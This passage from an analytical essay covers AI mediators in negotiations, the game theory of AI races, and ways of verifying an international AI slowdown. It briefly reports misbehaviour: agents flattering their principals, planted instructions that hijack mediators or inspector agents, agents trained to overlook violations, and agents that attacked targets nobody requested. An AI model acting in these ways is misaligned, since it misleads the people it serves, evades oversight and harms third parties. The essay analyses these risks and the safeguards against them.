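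The Habermas Machine itself may be harder to hijack, because its simulated election might reject a draft that ignored most of the group, and group members could criticise such a draft or vote against it. But the attacks tested were crude, and someone who knew which detector a mediator used could write an attack to get past it.

### Agents that flatter their principals

A negotiating agent can steer the outcome by telling its own principal what they want to hear. If a government's agent always calls its demands reasonable and predicts that the other side will give way, the government will hold out too long. According to Forethought, no one has yet solved the problem of getting an agent to serve its principal's real interests rather than please them in the short term. Parisi and colleagues warn that a facilitator might similarly drift towards satisfying the organiser who chose it instead of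 the group it serves.

An agent that flatters its principal does so in private, so publishing the negotiation would not expose the flattery. To check for it, the principal could ask a second model to assess the dispute without saying which side is theirs. If the second model rates their case much lower than the agent does, the agent may be flattering them. This check would miss any flattery that comes from how the principal described the facts, because both models would have the same description.

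### What each safeguard would catch

Publishing the inputs and rules is the easiest protection. If an organiser releases the question, the anonymised opinions, every candidate statement and all the rankings, anyone can recount the vote or check the submissions for instructions to the AI. Forethought suggests that this openness may be enough to deter abuse. However, publication would not reveal a bias in the model, and it would show future participants how to game the system. It also conflicts with the privacy that makes people candid. Two AI companies discussing a slowdown would not publish what concessions each could accept. A mediator that keeps their secrets could also keep those of a small group colluding against the public.

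An outside audit can find a bias that published rules don't reveal. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran posts about abortion through the publicly released version of "Explain this post", an X feature that uses the AI model Grok to add context to posts. Grok's context supported the post's position more often when the post opposed abortion than when it defended abortion rights. They traced the difference to a single guideline in X's instructions. An auditor could test a mediator similarly by swapping the sides, so that three supporters and two opponents become two supporters and three opponents, and checking whether its statement changes to match.

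An auditor who only asked a model for its opinions would miss much of the bias in its edits. In the post-editing experiment, the correlation between models' stated views and the direction of their edits was only 0.41, and on atheism the edits went against the stated views. Audits also cover only the topics and model version tested. A mediator could pass an audit on abortion and taxes but still favour its maker on the regulation of AI companies.

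Running rival mediators on the same opinions would reveal a bias that only one of them has. Members could rank the statements without knowing which system wrote each, and no single developer would control the candidates. But if all the mediators share a bias, their agreement will wrongly suggest that the statements are neutral. This is plausible, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies introduced largely similar biases. Rival mediators also receive the same question and submissions, so comparing them won't expose a loaded question or a false claim, and one planted instruction might affect several of them.

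Members can check the parts that concern them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* argues that members must be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents what they said. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. For large groups, they propose working in layers. A thousand residents would meet at 100 virtual tables of ten, the tables' statements would be combined into ten cluster statements, and those into one. Participants could inspect the result at each layer.

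This would catch an invented opinion or a misread preference, but only if people check, and few of Habermolt's users ever corrected what their agents had written. A member can also approve a summary that reports their own view correctly without knowing whose views it leaves out. Layers could make this worse. If 30 percent of residents hold a minority view and are spread evenly, they will be three out of ten at every table. A mediator that always followed the majority would remove their view from all 100 statements before the second layer began.

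A neutral operator removes the most obvious motive for steering. Forethought's design has a trusted third party run the mediator, with publicly readable code and cryptographic protection when the stakes are high. This would prevent one side from changing the instructions or reading the other's secrets. But an honest operator can still run a biased model, and Forethought says AI can't yet be verified as neutral enough to settle serious disputes. It suggests first running such systems alongside ordinary arbitration, so that people can compare the results before anyone is bound by them.

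Neutrality would be especially hard to arrange in talks about slowing AI development, because the companies that make the strongest models would be parties to the deal or competitors of the parties, and their governments might be too. An independent operator could use an older open model that every side can inspect, though its drafts would be somewhat worse.

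## Finding out what stops companies and states from slowing down

An honest, accurate AI mediator that doesn't steer the parties can still fail to slow a race, because the parties may not have a problem that a mediator can solve. Two companies might both want to slow down but keep going because each doubts that the other will. Or each might prefer to race whatever the other does. In both cases, outsiders would see two companies racing and blaming the competition.

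### Two games

Suppose two developers each choose between restraint and racing. If both restrain, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 1. A developer that restrains while its rival races gets 0. The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game then differ only in what a developer gets by racing alone:

| The developer's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain (either game) | 3 | 0 |
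| Race (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 |
| Race (assurance game) | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will restrain. On average, it can expect:

- 3*p* from restraint
- 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* from racing in the prisoner's dilemma
- 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from racing in the assurance game

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing scores one point more than restraint, whatever the developer believes. In the assurance game, restraint is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, or when *p* is above 1/2.

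Suppose that a mediator improves communication between the two, and *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6. In the assurance game, the value of restraint rises from 1.2 to 1.8 and the value of racing only from 1.4 to 1.6, so the developer switches to restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is still worth more than restraint, at 2.8 to 1.8, so the developer still races.

Even in the assurance game, the developer needs a reason to believe a rival's promise of restraint. A rival that secretly plans to race gets 2 points instead of 1 if it can persuade the developer to hold back, so honest and dishonest rivals would make the same promise. An action that a dishonest rival would avoid, such as letting in an auditor, is better evidence.

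The two developers may also have different payoffs. If one would get 4 by racing alone and the other only 2, the first will race whatever the other does. If the second knows this, it will race too, because it gets 1 if both race and 0 if it slows down alone. A mediator could not stop this race by building trust, since the second developer's distrust is justified.

### Five conditions for cooperation

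Competition can create a collective action problem in which each AI company takes less care than they would all like. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate: it trusts the others to cooperate (high trust), gains a lot if everyone cooperates (shared upside), loses little if it cooperates and the others don't (low exposure), gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation (low advantage), and does badly if nobody cooperates (shared downside).

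Each factor corresponds to one term in a general version of the calculation above. Call the payoffs *R* for mutual restraint, *T* for racing alone, *P* for mutual racing and *S* for restraining alone. If *R* is greater than *T*, and *P* is greater than *S*, restraint is better when *p* exceeds:

(*P* − *S*) / [(*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*)]

The table starts from the assurance game, where a developer slows down only if it is more than 50 percent confident that its rival will too, and changes one term at a time. The last column lists an AI tool that might bring about each change.

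| Condition | Change | Confidence needed | Tool that might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | 50% | A mediator, with an auditor that both sides accept |
| Shared upside | *R* rises from 3 to 3.5 | 40% | A mediator that finds joint projects, such as safety research |
| Low exposure | *S* rises from 0 to 0.5 | 33% | Monitoring that warns a cheated developer in time to catch up |
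| Low advantage | *T* falls from 2 to 1.5 | 40% | Monitoring that shortens a cheat's head start |
| Shared downside | *P* falls from 1 to 0.5 | 33% | Forecasts that show both sides the dangers of racing |

None of these half-point changes would be enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone scores one point more than mutual restraint. Turning it into an assurance game means making restraint more rewarding or cheating less rewarding, until mutual restraint scores higher than racing alone. A fine of more than one point for racing alone would be enough if every cheat had to pay it. If inspectors caught only half of all cheats, the fine would have to exceed two points.

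### Why rivals miss deals that would help both

Political scientists have long asked a similar question about war. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what stops them from reaching it.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. State A would win a war 60 percent of the time, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A can expect 50 from a war (60 − 10) and B can expect 30 (40 − 10), so both would be better off with any settlement that gave A between 50 and 70. The lack of a world government explains why they can fight, but not why they fail to choose a settlement that both prefer. Fearon considers three possible explanations for this failure.

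Private information is one obstacle. Suppose A has secretly developed weapons that raise its chance of winning to 80 percent, so it will now reject any offer below 70. B can't take A's word, because a weaker A would make the same claim to get a better deal. If B offers 60, they fight. The bargaining theorem described earlier shows that a mediator who only asks questions has the same difficulty. An AI auditor could check a state's weapons or a company's computing power, but not the resolve of either.

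A commitment problem can prevent a deal even if both sides know all the facts. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 60 percent today but will soon be 95 percent. A could then demand at least 85, leaving B with 15 or less. B can expect 30 from fighting now. A would gladly promise to keep to a 60–40 split, but nothing will make it keep that promise once it is stronger. Fearon therefore argues that preventive wars result from a commitment problem and not from a rival's growing power as such.

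This applies to AI, which could shift power quickly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, treats commitment problems as the greater danger. Verification could help by showing each side early whether the other had broken its word. A mediator could also divide an agreement into short stages, so neither side had to risk much before seeing whether the other had done its part.

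In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) speculate that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, might give countries new ways to bind themselves to their promises. But this would come too late for a pact meant to delay AGI.

Fearon's last explanation is that the parties cannot divide what they are fighting over. Only one prince can sit on a throne, for example. Fearon finds this less convincing, because states can usually compensate the loser, bring in other issues, take turns or draw lots. Drawing lots creates a commitment problem, though, since the loser has to accept the result.

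Rivals could share much of what they want from advanced AI, including medicines, computing power and control over how people use the technology, even if world domination looks indivisible. A mediator could search for deals that divide these benefits. *The IAEA Solution*, a theoretical study named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a deal in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Sometimes both countries do better by keeping such a deal, so it needs no outside enforcement. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, this works only if the gap between the countries is neither too large nor too small.

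All three explanations treat each state as a single rational actor. Fearon sets aside cases in which leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the consequences, although he considers them very important in practice. The equivalent in AI would be a company whose executives and shareholders profit from an early launch while the public bears much of the risk. A mediator between that company and its rival would not help, because the public would not be part of the negotiation. A government could learn what the public wants by consulting it, but would still have to regulate the company.

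### The case that racing pays

Writers disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a one-time game between the United States and China. In that game, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Repeated dealings would normally make cooperation easier, but not if the first side to cheat gains enough power to escape punishment.

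The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a bleaker version, a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear a rival's victory more. The article concludes that the rational choice is to ignore the risk of extinction, because everyone shares that risk but only the winner gets the prize.

A shared risk isn't enough to support this conclusion, because a catastrophe would also destroy the winner. A government could ignore the risk only if its own choice had no effect on it. Suppose a government values world domination at 10, a continued balance of power at 6 and a catastrophe at 0. If racing while the other side stops causes a catastrophe with probability *r*, it is worth 10(1 − *r*) on average, which is more than 6 only if *r* is below 40 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, it is worth 5, so the government would prefer that both sides stop. It might still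 race out of fear that the other side won't stop, but that is a problem of assurance.

Two governments with the same values can therefore be playing different games because they disagree about the danger. One that puts the risk at 20 percent will want to race even if its rival stops, while one that puts it at 50 percent won't. In that case, a forecasting tool or set of safety tests that both governments trusted might be more useful than a mediator. Either could also backfire by showing that the danger was smaller than the cautious government had thought.

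Some people argue for racing on safety grounds. In a 2024 essay that Rendall and colleagues discuss, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a comfortable American lead would leave time to slow down for safety work at the critical moment and let the United States negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would not attack before the United States got there, and that an American government would spend its lead on safety. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take power within the United States.

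Other writers see a real conflict over who gets what. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Suppose a freeze would preserve an American lead, making mutual restraint worth 3 to the United States but only 1.5 to China. If China could get 2 by racing alone, it would race even if it fully trusted the United States. Salib proposes that the United States be ready to threaten "throttling", which would make refusing a deal worse for China. The alternative is to offer China more. A mediator might find terms that both could accept, but one of them would have to give something up.

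### The case that restraint pays

Many writers think the race is an assurance game, which they often call a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone, so each goes after the stag only if confident that the other will. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), apply this to the United States and China. Their "stag" includes avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other. They blame much of the mistrust on poor communication, and a mediator would be most useful for helping with that.

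Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, work out in more detail how the race could be a stag hunt. They start with the payoffs that they attribute to supporters of racing, and revise them in three steps:

| | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
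| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers they add include loss of control, misuse, and war to stop a rival from getting AGI first. They doubt that the winner could dominate, because a rival might steal its models or sabotage its data centres, and because domination might require a large lead. One benefit of cooperation is a lower risk of military escalation.

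Their numbers are illustrative, and they ask readers to pay attention only to the order of the payoffs. Making mutual racing worse leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. After the next step, racing is still never worse than restraint, since it pays the same if the rival restrains and more if the rival races. Only the last step, adding the benefits of cooperation, turns the race into an assurance game. With their numbers, a country should then restrain if it thinks the chance that its rival will restrain is more than one in three.

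The case for restraint may be stronger than the table suggests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race endangers even the likely winner, but they don't subtract this danger from the payoff for racing alone. They also set aside the possibility that extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. If a race between two countries were worse for each of them than losing, each would do better to hold back even if the other was certain to race.

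Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival will race regardless. They consider that scenario unrealistic, partly because one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race. In 2025, they saw little sign that a race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and companies still released many models for anyone to download.

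Both of them worked with Rendall on the 2026 paper, which finds that China doesn't publicly appear determined to reach superintelligence first. American talk of a race could therefore start one. If so, accurate information about China's plans could do a lot of good. But a secret programme would leave few public signs, so China's public behaviour can't show whether it is trying to get there first.

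In later work on AGI, James Fearon argues, according to Rendall and colleagues, that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A country that lost the race could then still deter an attack. This would make winning less valuable and losing less frightening, which would give countries more reason to hold back.

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. This is a stronger claim than saying both would be better off if they stopped, which is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, restraint is rational for each state if it is confident enough that the other will show restraint too. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*,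 published the next day, addresses this condition by arguing that states can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, a paper by philosophers at KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, is more cautious. It argues that a moratorium would be in a state's own interest under certain conditions, and treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question. This seems the safest reading of the theory as a whole, because game theory can show when restraint would benefit a state, but not what leaders in Washington and Beijing want.

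The United States and China might also agree on something narrower than a general slowdown. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, notes that they disagree about surveillance, censorship and military uses of AI, but would both suffer if an AI system escaped human control. Wagman proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. Specified development work would slow or stop when those signs appeared. An AI mediator could help draft a list of warning signs, and forecasting tools could help set the threshold for each.

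### Is coordination as hard as people say?

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks what exactly makes a pause in AI development hard to coordinate. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have all said that AI poses a huge risk to humanity while building more of it. Grace asks whether, if the four decided together to pause, they would really be unable to win over the other people they needed or work out how to enforce the pause. Grace also asks whether China's leader is really impossible to contact or beyond incentives, or whether the others have nothing he wants.

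Each of these rhetorical questions points to a different obstacle. A missing phone number is a communication problem, which would be easy to fix. If the companies have nothing that China's leader wants, someone has to find something they can offer him. If he would build the technology no matter how dangerous it was to his own country, no mediator could help.

The weak point in Grace's argument is the assumption that the four would decide to pause. Someone can believe that AI is extremely dangerous but would be safest in their own hands. Such a person would rather stay ahead than have everyone stop, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Company leaders also answer to investors, and competition law can restrict agreements between rivals to hold back products. Still, Grace is right that "it's an arms race" doesn't explain anything by itself. People who say coordination is impossible should be able to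 say which obstacle prevents it.

### When information about a rival adds to the danger

It may seem that rivals would always be safer if they knew more about each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this depends on the race. In their model, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a research capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The chance that state 1 wins is:

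e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. If one state's performance is half a point higher, it wins 62 percent of the time when *m* is 1 and 95 percent when *m* is 6. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves both states with nothing. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between them.

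Learning about a rival's capability can make states compete less or more, depending on the gap between them. If the gap is large, they compete less, because the leader can be careful and stay ahead while the other has little hope of catching up. If it is small, each cuts safety to get ahead. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's level of safety is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, η, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a gap of 0.9 gives full safety, while a gap of 0.09 gives a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster.

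On average, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when small leads are highly decisive and enmity is high. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, the switch comes when *m* is about 6. Below that, openness is safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the four combinations with historical cases:

| | Rivals are close | Rivals are far apart |
|---|---|---|
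| Capabilities are secret | Lower risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | Higher risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| Capabilities are public | Higher risk: the space race | Lower risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

In the missile race, the Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The United States built missiles rapidly, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented much of this buildup. In the space race, information had the opposite effect, since the Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik in 1957 led the United States to speed up a programme that President Eisenhower had been content to run slowly. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit its categories.

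It isn't clear where AI belongs in this table. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter more when researchers know how effort turns into progress, as they often do when improving an existing technology. Work on today's leading models may fit that description. An intelligence explosion could also turn a lead of a few months into a huge one. But if rivals can steal or copy each other's models, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect, small leads may not matter much.

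The states in this model also choose their safety levels separately and cannot make a deal. According to an article in Lawfare, a truce makes more sense the closer two countries are in a race for a powerful military technology. The model and the article are compatible, because close rivals may have the most to gain from a truce and be in the most danger without one.

An AI tool for verification should therefore reveal only what an agreement requires. An auditor could confirm that both companies had stayed below a limit on training runs without revealing which had the better model. A tool that published detailed rankings of everyone's capabilities could prompt close rivals to race if they had no agreement to slow down.

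### Telling the obstacles apart

Before choosing a tool, a government or mediator could ask each party in confidence what it would do if it had proof that its rival had stopped. Different answers call for different help:

| Answer | Likely obstacle | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| "We would stop too" | Lack of assurance | A mediator and an auditor |
| "We would stop, but they would start again in secret" | A commitment problem | Continuous monitoring, short stages and penalties |
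| "We would stop if the terms were fairer" | A dispute over shares | A mediator that can add other issues to the deal |
| "We don't think it's dangerous enough to stop" | Disagreement about risk | Forecasts and safety tests that both sides trust |
| "We would carry on" | A wish to win, or to have the benefits of AI | Laws or incentives that change what racing pays |

Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark that America can't pause because China won't does not answer this question. He said what he expects China to do, but not what the United States would do if China stopped, so someone in either game could say the same thing.

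The parties may also lie. A company that intends to race has reason to say it would stop if others did, because this makes it look responsible and might persuade a rival to slow down. Its actions are better evidence. If it refuses a cheap inspection that would protect its trade secrets, its claim that it would stop if others did becomes harder to believe.

A mediator could also collect conditional pledges. Each company would privately sign a commitment to pause that took effect only if every other company on a list signed the same text by a certain date. If any company refused, the mediator would destroy the pledges without revealing who had signed. No company would risk being the only one to commit, although some might still cheat afterwards. This scheme doesn't require AI, but an AI mediator could help find a text that everyone would sign. A company that refused even on these terms could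 no longer claim that it was only waiting for its rivals to agree.

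## Making an agreement on restraint hold

A conditional pledge can get every company to sign at the same time, but any of them can still break it afterwards. Inspections can remove the incentive to cheat, even in a prisoner's dilemma between parties who don't trust each other, but only if inspectors catch enough of the cheating early enough.

### How many cheats inspectors must catch

Take the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which racing alone pays 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *q*. The other side then goes back to racing, so both get 1. On average, cheating pays:

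4(1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* = 4 − 3*q*

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when 4 − 3*q* is no more than 3, so *q* must be at least 1/3. Inspectors can therefore miss most cheats and still deter cheating. They must catch a larger share when racing alone is worth more. If it is worth 10 instead of 4, they must catch at least 7/9 of cheats, or about 78 percent.

Inspections also protect the party that keeps its word. It gets 1 instead of 0 whenever inspectors catch its rival in time, so restraint alone now pays *q* on average. Each side then needs less confidence in the other before restraint becomes the better choice:

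| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Average payoff from cheating | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Restraint never pays |
| 1/3 | 3 | 100% |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 2/3 | 2 | 25% |

Above 1/3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which each party prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint. Two parties who expect each other to race will still race, but a mediator, who could do nothing in the original game, can now help by changing those expectations.

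"In time" means before the cheat's lead becomes decisive. Suppose inspectors need two months to notice a secret training programme and one to confirm it, and the other government needs five more to restart its own. If a cheat can gain a decisive lead in six months, discovering the programme doesn't help, because the response takes eight. Late discoveries count as failures in the calculation, so an inspectorate that finds 60 percent of breaches, half of them too late, has a *q* of 0.3. The honest side must also keep the staff and chips it would need to restart, because a pause that broke up its research teams would make cheating more tempting.

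The honest side must also be willing to respond. In this game it is willing, because its payoff is 1 if it goes back to racing and 0 if it continues to show restraint. But a government that expected a renewed race to end in catastrophe might decide not to join it, and a rival that foresaw this would have less to fear from inspectors. Trade penalties would avoid this problem, because a government can impose them without building anything dangerous.

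False alarms can also destroy an agreement. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest party in 2 percent of months, the chance of at least one false accusation within two years is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38 percent. A second inspection would catch many of these mistakes, but it takes time that the other side may need to respond if the violation is real.

### What inspectors would check

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance if either might use all the resources of a state to cheat. They would start by having inspectors visit data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Governments could begin this immediately if they let the inspectors in.

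Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. A developer can spread one training run across many sites, and a hidden site may be hard to find. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, so it is easier to follow each chip from the factory.

Inspectors would then have to show that nobody was using the known chips for a forbidden training run. One method is to account for every chip's time. In a made-up example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If a forbidden run takes 1 million, the operator must account for more than 6.2 million to prove it didn't do one that month. But ten such sites with half a million unexplained hours each could have done the run together, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained hours across sites and months.

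Operators could falsify their records, so inspectors would repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. The inspectors would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to arrange.

Another method is to limit the connections between chips. Chips used to train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips used to answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of 128 chips, for example, but only slow ones to the outside. The group could still serve customers but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but wouldn't have to see any code.

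A limit on the size of training runs becomes less useful as methods improve. If developers halve the computing power they need each year, in two years a run within the limit could produce a model that would take four times the limit to train today. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, or also restrict how developers improve a model after its main training.

Governments might also want to test each other's models. Inspectors would have to know they were testing the real model and not a weaker substitute, and the owner would want to keep the model's workings secret. Some chips have a protected area that could be restricted to code both sides had approved, but today's versions may not withstand an attack by a state. Even a secure test would be limited, because researchers don't yet know how to test for many of the properties that matter.

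Inspectors can also use interviews and whistleblower programmes, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be effective because both have strong precedents and could expose many kinds of violation. They conclude that, with enough political will, countries could probably verify many agreements even very soon. But most of the methods they describe need years of research first, so an early agreement would depend heavily on inspectors with access to buildings and staff.

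### Chips that report on themselves

Hardware could do some of this checking without an inspector present. A chip might prove roughly where it is by replying to servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

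A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, adds a security processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could check the chip's memory against the work its owner had declared, or control which other chips the chip could connect to. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

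Each bloc would worry that the other had built in a secret way to defeat the device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that each bloc make its own security processor and that every device contain both. If the processors' outputs ever differed, the device would lock. The blocs would still need an enclosure that both trusted, or several nested enclosures.

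Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in every thousand. If a country slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. With 3,000 it would be 95 percent. A secret training run needs many compromised devices, so sampling is a good defence against it. But stealing a model might take only one, and the sample would almost certainly miss it.

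These methods rely on physics, cryptography and careful manufacturing. None of them requires better AI assistants, although AI might help engineers design the devices. Someone who wants verification soon could therefore fund hardware research without waiting for a trustworthy AI inspector.

### Where AI could help inspectors

AI would be most useful for reading records. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could direct AI agents to search a company's records for possible violations, which people would then review. Suppose a company has a million internal messages, ten of which reveal a forbidden project. If an AI finds eight of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest, people have to read about 1,000 messages instead of a million. But fewer than 1 percent of the flagged messages reveal anything, so no government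 should retaliate based on the AI's flags alone.

The agents could be the company's own or come from outside. The company's own agents already know its systems, but the company might have trained them to overlook certain projects. If an agent comes from outside, staff could hide instructions to it in the files it reads. Inspectors could test either kind by planting fake evidence of a violation and seeing whether the agent reports it.

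A confidential AI inspector, like the jointly hired auditor described earlier, would go further and examine secret code or weapons research. Scher and Thiergart say that a mutually trusted AI could check complicated claims without revealing the secrets behind them, but only if AI technology develops favourably. The inspector would also need to run on secure hardware, or the hardware's owner could tamper with its answer.

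Developers might also train AI systems to refuse work that would break an international agreement. A government that relied on AI for much of its research would then find it harder to cheat. Scher and Thiergart think this training is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but for future systems it may be as hard as solving alignment. Relying on this method to enforce a pause would be risky if the pause was meant to give researchers time to solve alignment.

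### How growing computing power shortens the time to respond

An agreement that inspectors can enforce today may fail later, even if nobody breaks it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. In the model, if the leader stopped alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it gets about 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries and has less left to learn as the gap closes.

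In a mutual pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The gap between their models stays the same, but the longer the pause lasts, the faster the trailing country could close it by cheating. By month 24, that would take only 5.74 months. Inspectors, who could take half a year to find a breach earlier in the pause, would then have to find it almost at once.

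Faster detection costs more. Gan assumes that each country will accept the agreement only if it gains more from the pause than the necessary monitoring costs. In the main example, this stops being true when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months:

| Conditions | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
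| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |

Safety research helps because it makes the pause more valuable to both countries and cheating less attractive. The best argument for AI inspectors is in the third row. If AI could halve the cost of monitoring, the agreement would last about 13 months longer, although nobody has shown that AI would save that much.

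Gan compares these results with Plan A, in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. That pause would last 60 months, about twice as long as the longest agreement in the table. In the model, the deadline exists because computing power keeps growing, so a pact that limited new chips as well as new AI models would delay the deadline or remove it.

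The numbers of months are illustrative, because Gan chose the inputs to describe a scenario, not to estimate any country's real capabilities. The time available depends heavily on how alike the rivals are. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months and require about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the security risk of letting a rival look inside, which political scientists have suggested is a main reason arms control is rare.

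### Anthropic's slowdown

The events of 2026 show what has led AI developers to hold back so far. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The essay appeared days after an Anthropic employee quit over safety, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

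Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law restricts such agreements. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, limited to what they could verify. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which Amodei called the key to verifying the others.

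In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given this access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The arrangement gives outsiders a better chance of discovering a broken promise, though Anthropic made the promise voluntarily and could withdraw the access.

The company went further in November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given that leading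 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but forecasters expected the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

No rival had promised to wait in return, and only Anthropic's own word binds it to the delay. The decision shows that a leading company will sometimes give up a little of its lead on its own, but not that it would give up a year.

Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first (race pressure) and partly because AI promises great benefits (benefit pressure). A verified agreement with China could relieve the race pressure.

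The essay also describes a way to spread restraint without an agreement. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. Amodei says that after a few recruits do so, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is Amodei's own account of Anthropic's influence, but it is plausible for practices that would harm a company less than losing good researchers, whereas a long halt to training would harm it much more.

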